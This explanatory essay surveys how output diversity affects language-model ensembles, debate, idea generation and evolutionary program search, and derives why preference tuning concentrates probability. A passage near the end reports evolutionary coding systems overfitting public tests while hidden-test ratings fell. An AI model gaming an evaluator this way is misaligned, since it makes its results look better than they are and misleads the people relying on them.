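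These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the size of the gain for frontier systems is uncertain. The gain should be small on benchmarks where those systems already answer nearly every question correctly. It could be larger on harder benchmarks if their most frequent answer is correct more often than a single sample is.

### The arithmetic of independent errors

The mathematics of voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose three voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are right is

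3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.441 + 0.343 = 78.4%.

If the three voters always give the same answer, the majority is right only 70% of the time. The general formula for an odd number of voters N, each right with probability p, adds up the probabilities of every possible majority:

P(majority right) = Σ C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N−k), for k from (N + 1)/2 to N.

As the number of independent voters grows, the accuracy of their majority vote approaches 100% if each voter is right more than half the time, and zero if each is right less than half the time. With three independent voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

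Real voters usually fall between full independence and identical answers. If ρ is the average correlation between their errors, N voters carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five voters count as 1.7, and no number of voters counts as more than two. The formula strictly describes how much averaging reduces random variation, so it is only a rough guide to the accuracy of a vote.

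Repeated samples from one model are independent on any given question, but their errors are correlated across a set of questions because some questions are harder for the model than others. If the model always gets the same 70% of questions right and always fails the rest, the correlation is 1 and voting leaves accuracy at 70%. If it has a 70% chance of getting each question right, the correlation is zero and a large vote brings accuracy close to 100%. The average correlation in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments was 0.78, much nearer to the first case.

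For groups that average numerical predictions instead of voting, Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, gave the same split of the error that Kamigaito and colleagues apply to scores:

ensemble error = average individual error − disagreement.

The squared error of an ensemble's mean prediction equals the models' average squared error minus their disagreement. Disagreement, which Kamigaito and colleagues call diversity, is the average squared distance of the predictions from their own mean. Suppose the true value is 10 and two models predict 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. The mean prediction is 10.5, and each model is 2.5 away from it, so the disagreement is 2.5² = 6.25. The ensemble's squared error is 6.5 − 6.25 = 0.25, which matches the squared distance from 10.5 to 10.

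If the models had predicted 12 and 13 instead, their individual errors would still be 4 and 9, but the disagreement would drop to 0.25 and the ensemble's error would be 6.25. Averaging cancels errors on opposite sides of the truth and does little about errors on the same side. Disagreement also helps only to the extent that it doesn't raise the individual errors. If the first prediction is 8, moving the second from 13 to 20 increases the disagreement to 36, but the ensemble's error grows to 16.

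Samples from one language model often seem to err on the same side of the true answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked ten models for order-of-magnitude estimates in physics, geography and demographics. About 87% of the squared error came from a bias that a model repeated across its samples on a given question, so averaging those samples reduced the error by only about 6%. Averaging one answer from each of five different models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, cut the error by 26% compared with the average member and also beat the best member. Even so, all the models erred in the same direction on 31.5% of the questions, though some of the reference answers were implausible.

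### How often different models make the same mistake

Whether several models can correct one another depends on how much their mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

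Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people who take the same test presumably share misconceptions too. Agreeing on wrong answers more often than chance predicts therefore doesn't show that the models copied one another. For a vote, though, the overlap matters more than its cause.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, approached the question with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An earlier measure, error consistency, therefore takes the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible:

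(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models matched on 91% of questions, the result would be (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues extended this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probabilities a model gives each option. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that mistakes grew more similar as accuracy rose. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models with instruction tuning, a form of post-training.

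More recent results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions, and when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Even when errors are independent, a vote can be less accurate than its best member if the other members are much weaker. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, all with independent errors. A vote among the three is right only 79% of the time. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar gap when they chose the best five-model group out of 56 on half of their questions and tested it on the other half. The group scored 83.2%, far above its members' average of 61%, but its strongest member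 scored 86.8% alone.

Weighting the votes can reduce the damage. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, points out that a large family of closely related models contributes about one independent vote but gets as many votes as it has members. Giving each family a single vote corrects this when the families differ in size and each is usually right.

### Models that read each other's answers

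Simple voting doesn't work for free text, because two good essays never match. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method in which several models (the proposers) answer a prompt separately and another model (the aggregator) combines their answers into one response. The process can repeat over several layers. With six open models and three layers, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 57.5% for GPT-4o. This benchmark uses a GPT-4 model to compare responses to 805 instructions with reference responses, so it measures one model's preferences more than correctness.

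Wang and colleagues attributed part of the gain to diversity. In a two-layer version, proposals from six different models led to a score of 61.3%, while six samples from one model led to 56.7%. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, repeated the comparison with a stronger single proposer, WizardLM-2-8x22B, and got the opposite result. Six samples from it, a setup they call Self-MoA, scored 65.7%, while the mixture of six models scored 59.1%. Scores in the original paper had hinted at this. Its 56.7% matches the score it lists for Qwen1.5-110B as the proposer, but it lists 63.8% for WizardLM, which is higher than the mixture's 61.3%.

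Self-MoA also did well on tasks with definite right and wrong answers. Li and colleagues used three models that specialised in general knowledge, code and maths, and tried 13 mixtures of them. With the same aggregator, six samples from the best model for each task beat every mixture on every task, although on general knowledge the margin over the best mixture was only 0.1 points. This comparison favours Self-MoA somewhat, because it requires knowing which model is best for each task. When the questions came from all three areas, two of the mixtures beat Self-MoA, by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

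Across more than 200 runs, Li and colleagues measured the proposals' diversity with the Vendi score and their quality by the proposers' average performance. Results improved with both but were more sensitive to quality, and the best results usually came from high-quality proposals with fairly low diversity. A different model is worth including only if its answers are nearly as good as those they replace.

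Multi-agent debate lets models respond to one another before the final answer is chosen. *Debate or Vote* (2025) formalizes the usual protocol. Each agent (a copy of one model, or one of several models) answers alone, then reads some of the other agents' answers and revises its own over several rounds. A vote typically decides the final answer.

In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments with copies of a single model, two rounds of revision raised average accuracy on grade-school maths from 34% to 62% for teams of five. The size of the team made almost no difference: accuracy rose 26.5 points with one other copy and 26.6 with 29. Much of this gain probably came from a second chance to work through the problem, since the prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, but the experiment didn't test a model revising its answer alone. But six of the 13 models were significantly less accurate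 in teams of 30 than in teams of five. When several agents share an early mistake, the others may adopt it, and the group loses the independence that made it useful.

Any method that overrides the majority answer can introduce errors as well as correct them. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) therefore counts the two separately and finds that methods with similar accuracy gains can introduce different numbers of new errors.

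### Can diversity beat ability?

A well-known theorem seems to support a much stronger claim for diversity. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*, imagine a set of possible solutions, each with a value, and a pool of problem solvers who try to improve on whatever solution they start from. Members of a group take turns, each starting from the best solution so far, until nobody can improve it. The theorem needs four main assumptions:

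- A solver never makes a solution worse, and stays at the best one after reaching it.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can improve it.
- One solver has the highest average performance, with no ties.

Under these assumptions, if the pool is large enough, a random group of some size will outperform a group of the same size containing the best individual solvers.

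In a small example, four designs have values of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ann can turn designs 1 and 2 into design 3, but can't improve design 3. Bob can turn design 3 into design 4, but can't improve designs 1 or 2. If they are equally likely to start from any of the four designs, Ann reaches an average value of 3.25 and Bob 2.75. Two people with Ann's skills still average 3.25, because neither can improve design 3. Ann and Bob together always reach design 4.

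The proof extends this to large groups. A big enough random group almost certainly includes every type of solver and so finds the best solution. When the pool is much larger than the group, the top performers are all copies of the single best solver and get stuck wherever it does. In Hong and Page's simulations, solvers searched a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value, and random groups of ten again beat the ten best individuals.

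Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objected that the theorem is trivial because its assumptions guarantee that the random group succeeds and that the clones it is compared with sometimes fail. She also showed that the theorem as published needs a further condition to exclude ties in value between solutions. She argued that the random groups in the simulations did well because of randomness, which is known to help search algorithms, and that diversity contributed little.

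Singer (2019) replied to this last point in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defending diversity as the explanation for the simulated groups' success. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, found that the result depends on the problem. When they made the landscape less random, so that neighbouring solutions had similar values, groups of the best performers could do better. The triviality objection describes the proof fairly, but it doesn't undermine the mechanism in the example. The theorem can't establish how often real problems and real groups meet its assumptions.

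For language models, the first assumption is the hardest to meet, because it requires every member to recognise whether a change is an improvement. Software with good tests comes fairly close to meeting it, and in that case the theorem is a reason to have a weaker model with different methods work on the best solution so far, instead of running the strongest model again. A majority vote includes no such check. In the test on Colombian law, the group nearly always included a model with the right answer, but voting provided no way to tell which model that was.

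The clones in the theorem also differ from repeated samples of a language model. Hong and Page's solvers always do the same thing from the same starting point, so a second copy adds nothing. A model that still varies its approach can solve some problems on one attempt after getting stuck on another, which is one reason Self-MoA can work. This benefit shrinks as the model's attempts become more uniform.

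*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if language models' errors are independent, the best voting group of a given size consists of the most accurate models. Replacing a strong model with a weaker one can help only when the strong models' errors are correlated. In one of the paper's examples, a group of models from different families with an average accuracy of 72% answers a question correctly, while a group with an average of 81% fails because nearly all of its GPT models make the same mistake.

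## Creative and scientific ideas: the value of a wide spread of candidates

Majority voting selects the answer a model gives most often. But someone looking for a product to launch or a hypothesis to test wants the best idea, even if the model rarely produces it, and can discard the rest.

### Why the best idea counts for more than the average

A company may collect hundreds of product ideas and build only one. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) treat each idea as a random draw from a distribution of quality. Following earlier innovation research, they say the best draw improves with more ideas, higher average quality, and more variance in quality. Variance helps because the company loses little by discarding a bad idea, while an exceptionally good one may earn enough to make up for all the others.

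If quality follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the expected quality of the best of n independent ideas is

expected best = mean + m(n) × standard deviation,

where m(n) is the expected largest value among n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.16 for 5 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Here are three sources that each supply 100 ideas:

| Source | Mean | Standard deviation | Distinct ideas | Expected best |
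|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide spread | 5 | 1 | 100 | 7.5 |
| Better average, narrow spread | 5.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 6.8 |
| Wide spread, mostly repeats | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6.2 |

The second source's ideas are better on average, but it would have to produce about 20,000 of them to match the best of the first source's 100. The third source draws from the same distribution as the first, but 95 of its ideas repeat the other five, so it has only five distinct draws.

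A higher average can also make up for a lot of repetition. A source with a mean of 5.6 and a standard deviation of 1 needs only about 22 distinct ideas to reach an expected best of 7.5. Real ideas may be more unequal in value than a normal distribution allows, in which case the number of distinct ideas matters more.

The usual measures of diversity can detect repeated content, as in the third row, but they don't measure the spread in quality, because very different ideas can be equally mediocre.

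### Product ideas

Terwiesch and colleagues compared 200 product ideas that MBA students wrote in 2021 with 200 that GPT-4 wrote in 2023. The products had to suit college students and cost $50 or less. GPT-4 received the same prompt as the students for half of its ideas, and for the other half the prompt also included six successful ideas from earlier classes. College-age Americans then rated how likely they would be to buy each product.

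Average purchase intent was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for GPT-4's ideas from the plain prompt and 49.3% for its ideas from the prompt with examples. The standard deviations were similar, so GPT-4 also had an advantage among the best ideas, producing 35 of the 40 rated highest.

GPT-4's ideas were also much more alike than the students' ideas. The average cosine similarity between GPT-4's ideas was 0.41 with the plain prompt and 0.43 with examples, compared with 0.22 for the students. When the researchers had a model rewrite all the ideas, 80% to 90% of the gap remained, so most of the difference came from content rather than style.

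This result is awkward for the capability argument, because the less diverse source produced most of the best ideas. The student ideas farthest from anything GPT-4 suggested also tended to have lower purchase intent, so GPT-4 doesn't seem to have missed an area with especially good ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues still worry that breakthroughs may lie in areas GPT-4 explored less, and respondents to a survey about cheap products for students might not recognise one. The comparison also can't separate the effect of diversity from that of average quality, because GPT-4 differed from the students in both. By the formula above, GPT-4 would have done better still if it had kept its average quality and repeated itself less.

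Terwiesch and colleagues also found this lower diversity in data from three other studies, which used GPT-3 or GPT-4 for other tasks, such as finding new uses for an object and proposing businesses that reuse waste.

Later models did better, though unevenly. On mean embedding distance, the students scored 0.77, GPT-4 Turbo 0.76, DeepSeek R1 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.68 and the original GPT-4 0.59. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, scored only 0.50, and a disproportionate number of its ideas were desk organisers. A pool of ideas from four developers' models scored 0.763, which was statistically indistinguishable from the students' score. But the best model in the pool scored 0.756 on its own, so pooling mainly protected against choosing one of the narrower models.

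Generating more ideas also helps. As the number of model ideas rose from 100 to 1,000, their coverage of the range of possible products grew without levelling off and almost matched that of the students' ideas. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) used the same task and estimated that its basic prompt could produce about 3,700 different ideas. It based this estimate on how often ideas repeated (13.8% of the time), since a sample with fewer repeats probably comes from a larger pool.

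Diversity also depends on how the ideas are sampled. When Terwiesch and colleagues asked GPT-4o for one idea in each of many separate sessions, the ideas were much less diverse than when they asked for long lists. A model writing a list has its earlier ideas in context and can avoid repeating them, while separate sessions all tend to start with the ideas the model is most likely to produce.

### Research ideas

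*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is the best-known test of research ideas. Forty-nine recruited researchers in natural language processing each wrote a proposal on one of seven topics within ten days. For each proposal, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied another on the same topic. The agent retrieved related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. One of the researchers running the study also picked a second set of 49 from the agent's ideas by hand. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing where they came from.

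On a ten-point scale, the reviewers gave the human proposals an average of 4.84 for novelty, the agent's top-ranked ones 5.64 and the hand-picked ones 5.81. Both differences from the human average were statistically significant. The model's proposals scored slightly, but not significantly, lower on feasibility.

Selection gave the model an advantage, because the study compared its best ideas with fairly typical ideas from experts. The model's proposals were the top picks from thousands of ideas, while the human writers said that theirs ranked, on average, at about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

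Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, even though the prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction to avoid them. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 4,000 distinct ideas would be about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 200 about 2.7, so the repetition would lower the quality of the best idea by a little under one standard deviation.

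The true number of distinct ideas may be higher than 200. Si and colleagues counted an idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier one exceeded 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that answers to one prompt can exceed that threshold even when their ideas differ. A late idea in this pool was compared with thousands of earlier ones, so it had many chances to be wrongly counted as a duplicate. However, the two teams used different data, and Si and colleagues chose their threshold after inspecting pairs by hand.

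More recent models also tend towards certain kinds of research idea. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) reconstructed, for each of 11,683 published papers, a short list of earlier work that could have led to it. Nine model settings, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, proposed new ideas from the same lists. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, sorted all the ideas by the kind of gap they addressed and the kind of contribution they made, with seven categories for each.

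Only 12.1% of the human ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the AI ideas, depending on the model. The human ideas were as varied as if they had been split evenly among about 6.1 of the seven kinds of gap. The equivalent figure for the models ranged from 2.9 to 4.4.

Part of this difference may come from the prompt, since asking the models to identify gaps across the supplied papers may have encouraged proposals that connect them. The human ideas also came from thousands of research teams. Each model gave one idea per list, so the study measures variety across prompts, not among repeated samples from the same prompt. Still, the results suggest that a researcher who uses one model for many projects will often get the same type of suggestion.

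Varying the papers a model is given can make its research ideas more diverse. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) examined 45,000 ideas from ten open models on 15 machine learning topics. Ideas based on the same papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas generated without any literature. But when the researchers combined ideas based on different sets of papers, four of the five retrieval methods increased diversity, by 10.2% to 18.1%. A user who wants many research ideas would therefore do better to change the papers between samples.

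### One user's gain and the loss across many users

A model can improve each person's work and still make everyone's work more alike. Doshi and Hauser reported this pattern for creative writing in 2024, according to both Terwiesch and colleagues and *IDEAFix* (2026). Lee and Chung (2024) found that people using ChatGPT had more creative ideas for everyday problems, such as choosing a gift, than people working alone or with a web search. Meincke and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that the ChatGPT users' ideas were less diverse as a group.

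Using a different company's model may not make the ideas more varied. *IDEAFix* found that models from several providers gave similar ideas, with a strong bias towards digital technology.

Suppose 100 writers each have a story premise of their own, and these premises have a mean quality of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. If the writers all ask a model for a premise instead and get the same one, with a quality of 6, the average writer gains one point. But an editor who wants the single best premise now gets a 6, when the best of the writers' own premises would have been about 7.5.

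Only the editor's loss bears on the capability argument. The writers' gain comes from the quality of a single answer, and it would be just as large if the model gave every user that same answer. The editor loses because the pool they choose from is less varied. A person who asks a model for 100 ideas and picks the best is in the same position. If nobody chooses from the pool, sameness across users may still make culture duller or give shoppers less choice, but it doesn't make the model worse at finding a good idea.

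Science is a mixed case, because researchers can build on the best results from anywhere. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Hao and colleagues, who analyzed more than 41 million papers and found that AI tools made individual scientists more productive but narrowed the range of topics that science as a whole explored. Whether this made the best discoveries worse depends on what the neglected topics would have yielded.

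### When judging is the bottleneck

The calculations so far assume that someone can recognise the best idea. One objection is that most unusual ideas are bad, so a wide spread is worth little to a person who can't tell which ones are good.

The formula can include this. Suppose a judge scores n ideas and picks the highest, and the scores have a correlation of r with true quality. If both are normally distributed, the expected quality of the chosen idea is

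mean + r × m(n) × standard deviation.

With 100 distinct ideas from each of the first two sources in the earlier table, this gives:

| Correlation between score and quality | Mean 5, standard deviation 1 | Mean 5.5, standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect judge) | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| 0.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| 0 (random choice) | 5.0 | 5.5 |

If the judge is equally accurate on both sources, the source with the wider spread is better only when the correlation is above about 0.4. With a less accurate judge, the source with the higher average is the better choice.

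For research proposals, human judges may well fall short of that. Si and colleagues split their reviewers into two halves and tested whether the halves agreed on which proposals were in the top and bottom quarters. They agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same test on finished papers submitted to a major machine learning conference gave 71.9%. The best language model judge matched the human reviewers 53.3% of the time.

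In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out proposals from the earlier experiment, 24 from the model and 19 from humans. Each researcher was randomly assigned a proposal on one of their preferred topics, worked on it for about 100 hours and wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing whether each idea came from the model or a human.

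| | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Model ideas, overall score | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Human ideas, overall score | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly further than scores for the human ones on every measure that both reviews used. The model's ideas ended up with lower scores, but with so few projects, the final difference wasn't significant. Scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for excitement about the model's ideas the correlation was moderately negative. Choosing from a large pool favours ideas that look better than they are, which may explain part of the model's larger drop.

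Better judging also takes a lot of time. In the first study a review took about 32 minutes, so one person would need over 100 hours to review 200 distinct ideas. Carrying out all 200 would take 20,000 hours, at about 100 hours each. The objection is therefore strong for research ideas that people judge on paper, since extra variety adds candidates that nobody can rank reliably or find the time to test.

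### Letting experiments do the judging

The objection is weaker when a computer can easily test each idea. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a model's research ideas into code, runs the experiments and returns a score. One task was to improve a method for training a small model to solve maths problems, and the other was to speed up the training of a small language model.

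The team first used the scores to guide a search. In the first round, the ideas model wrote only new ideas. In later rounds, it wrote some variants of earlier successes and some ideas that had to differ from what it had already tried. The search raised accuracy on the maths task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student on a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the training task, it cut the time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, far slower than the best human result of 2.1 minutes.

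With GPT-5, the search also clearly beat generating the same number of ideas independently and keeping the best. This shows that feedback from earlier experiments helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of variety. On the maths task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the winning idea by finding one useful simplification early and then tuning its settings.

Reinforcement learning on the same scores gave a different result. The training used the open model Qwen3-30B and gave failed experiments a reward of zero. On the maths task, the average score of the ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, but the best score in each round did not clearly improve. On the training task, two simple ideas accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 by the end.

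Si and colleagues attribute the convergence to the reward. Complicated ideas more often failed to run, so the model could raise its average by proposing simple ones that reliably worked. This is the result to expect from the best-of-many calculation when training improves the average and repetition removes most of the distinct draws. But the model may not have had any better ideas to find, so the result doesn't prove that repetition held back the best idea. The team tried penalising similar ideas but stopped after seeing no clear gain in the first rounds.

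### Program search with an archive

Some systems are designed to keep different solutions in play while they search. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve use a language model to write and improve computer programs, in a loop that resembles natural selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how researchers used AlphaEvolve to find new mathematical constructions. OpenEvolve is an open-source system that follows the same approach, and *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) sets out its steps:

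1. A person supplies a task, a starting program and an evaluator, which runs any candidate program and returns a score.
2. The system picks a parent program from an archive of earlier ones, along with a few others as inspiration.
3. The language model reads these programs and proposes a change to the parent.
4. The system applies the change, runs the new program and scores it.
5. It saves the new program if it beats the one that currently holds its place in the archive, and then returns to step 2.

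The archive preserves variety through a method called MAP-Elites, which divides programs into cells according to traits other than their score and keeps only the best program in each cell. OpenEvolve's traits are the program's length and how much its code differs from other programs. Suppose the best short program scores 85 and the best long one scores 60. A new long program that scores 65 would lose to the short one on score alone, but in the archive it replaces the other long program and can become a parent. If its approach has more room for improvement, its descendants may eventually score above 85.

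These systems also divide their programs into islands, separate populations that evolve mostly on their own, so that one early success can't take over the search. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) introduces DeepEvolve, in which each island occasionally sends its best program to its neighbours.

Later systems do more to prevent repetition. According to *AgenticEvolve* (2026), ShinkaEvolve rejects programs that aren't novel enough. *TurboEvolve* (2026) has the model write several candidates in one call, so one bad or redundant candidate doesn't waste the attempt.

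The most demanding assumption of Hong and Page's theorem is that solvers can recognise an improvement. Program search comes close to satisfying it, so variety should help there if it helps anywhere.

### What happens without the archive

*CodeEvolve* (2025) used a 30-billion-parameter open model to run ablations, which remove one part of a system to find out how much it contributes, on AlphaEvolve's benchmark problems. One problem is to pack 32 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result on this problem, and the MAP-Elites archive and the pattern of exchange between islands were both important to that improvement. With 26 circles, a naive baseline could match the full system, but it needed more than twice as many evaluations.

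*CodeEvolve*'s total of 2.93956 is only slightly higher than AlphaEvolve's 2.93794, though small improvements count on a mathematical record. Removing the archive also changes which programs the model reads and how good they are, so the ablation shows that the archive is useful, but not that variety is the reason.

*ParEVO* (2026), a system that writes parallel programs, also includes a version without the archive. The full system found fast programs for problems where simpler versions produced no working program. But it also used a model fine-tuned for the task, which may explain some of its advantage.

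*Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) tested this more closely by varying how often the search combined programs from different islands. With no mixing, the method resembled FunSearch. Performance improved steadily as the probability of mixing rose to 0.5, the highest value tested. Grouping similar programs within each island also helped. These results support giving the model different programs to combine, but they come from one task, and frequent mixing could eventually make the islands more alike.

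Other evidence suggests that the design of the search matters less than its builders hope. *The Little Scientist* (2026) compared several systems, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve, on one benchmark. Every type of system reached the same narrow band of scores, from 0.857 to 0.877. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gideoni and colleagues in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems.

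Pelleriti and colleagues examined 121 search runs across four systems, five models and 16 tasks, and found much repetition despite the archives. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines the same search had deleted earlier. The most common change was adjusting a number. Changes to a program's overall structure or efficiency, or the use of a new software library, were more likely to raise the score but less common.

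Even an automatic evaluator can choose badly if it tests only part of what matters. Pelleriti and colleagues took the programs that scored best on the public tests for programming contest problems and retested them on hidden cases. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems: their programs had improved on the public tests but not on the hidden ones. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points, whereas OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the same problem.

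## Why preference tuning concentrates probability on few answers

Preference tuning tends to make a model's answers less varied, partly for a mathematical reason. Even if raters only slightly prefer one answer to another, the model that best satisfies the training objective may give the preferred answer nearly every time.

### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and r(y) the reward for that answer. The reference model, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, gives the same answer with probability π_ref(y). RLHF looks for the π that maximises

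Σ π(y) r(y) − β × KL(π, π_ref).

The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, in which

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

This is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise.

Without the penalty, a model does best by always giving an answer with the highest reward. If several answers tie, giving only one of them is still optimal, as Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization*.

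With the penalty, the optimum is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting that into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*. Perfect training would therefore multiply each answer's original probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescale. DPO has the same optimum.

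### From a majority of raters to near-certainty

The reward usually comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability

exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))).

If a share p of raters prefers y, then exp(r(y)) and exp(r(y′)) are in the ratio p to 1 − p. Putting this into the optimum gives

π*(y) / π*(y′) = π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

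Slocum and colleagues state as a proposition that preference tuning raises the raters' preferences to the power 1/β. They report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and β is 0.1. If raters split 80/20, their 4:1 odds become 4¹⁰:1 in the tuned model, or about a million to one, so it gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. A 60/40 split becomes about 98/2.

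| Raters who prefer the answer | Model gives it at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | ~100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | ~100% |

The KL penalty does little to prevent this because dropping one of two answers adds little to it. If preferences split 60/40, the two answers' rewards differ by log 1.5, or 0.41. A model that switches from giving each answer half the time to always giving the majority's answer raises its average reward by 0.20. The switch also raises the KL term by log 2, or 0.69, but when β is 0.1 this increases the penalty by only 0.07. At β = 1 the penalty would increase by 0.69, which is more than the gain in reward.

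Slocum and colleagues use a geometry problem to show how this could make a model less capable. Suppose 60% of the solutions that raters prefer use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but this problem can only be solved with coordinates. With a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, the tuned model would try coordinates in 1.7% of its attempts. In ten attempts, it would have a 16% chance of using them at least once, compared with 99.4% for a model that used them 40% of the time.

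The example assumes that the preference for constructions carries over from other problems. A rater who could check the answer to this problem would presumably prefer the solution that worked. The example also treats all solutions by one method as a single answer. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) shows that the same amplification applies to whole groups of answers if every answer in one group receives a higher reward than every answer in the other. Real groups overlap, since a clear solution with coordinates can easily score higher than a muddled classical one. The minority method would therefore probably keep more probability than the example suggests.

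### Which part of the objective is responsible

Slocum and colleagues trace the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, which they split into two parts:

−β × KL(π, π_ref) = β × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref).

H(π) is the model's entropy. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, −Σ π(y) log π_ref(y), which is high when the model gives answers that the reference model would rarely give. One setting, β, therefore controls both how varied the answers are and how close they stay to the reference model. A developer who lowers β to give the reward more weight also weakens the incentive for variety.

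If entropy has its own weight α, the optimum is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α). At α = 1, the raters' 60/40 split stays 60/40 under a neutral reference model, even if β is 0.1. Soft Preference Learning, a training method from Slocum and colleagues, sets α and β separately.

The entropy part of the KL penalty is the only part of the objective that favours variety for its own sake, so it is a little misleading to say that the penalty causes the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward and argues that the penalty merely opposes this pressure. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model can give keeps some probability at the optimum. That is compatible with Slocum and colleagues'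 result, since an answer with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not appear in a hundred samples.

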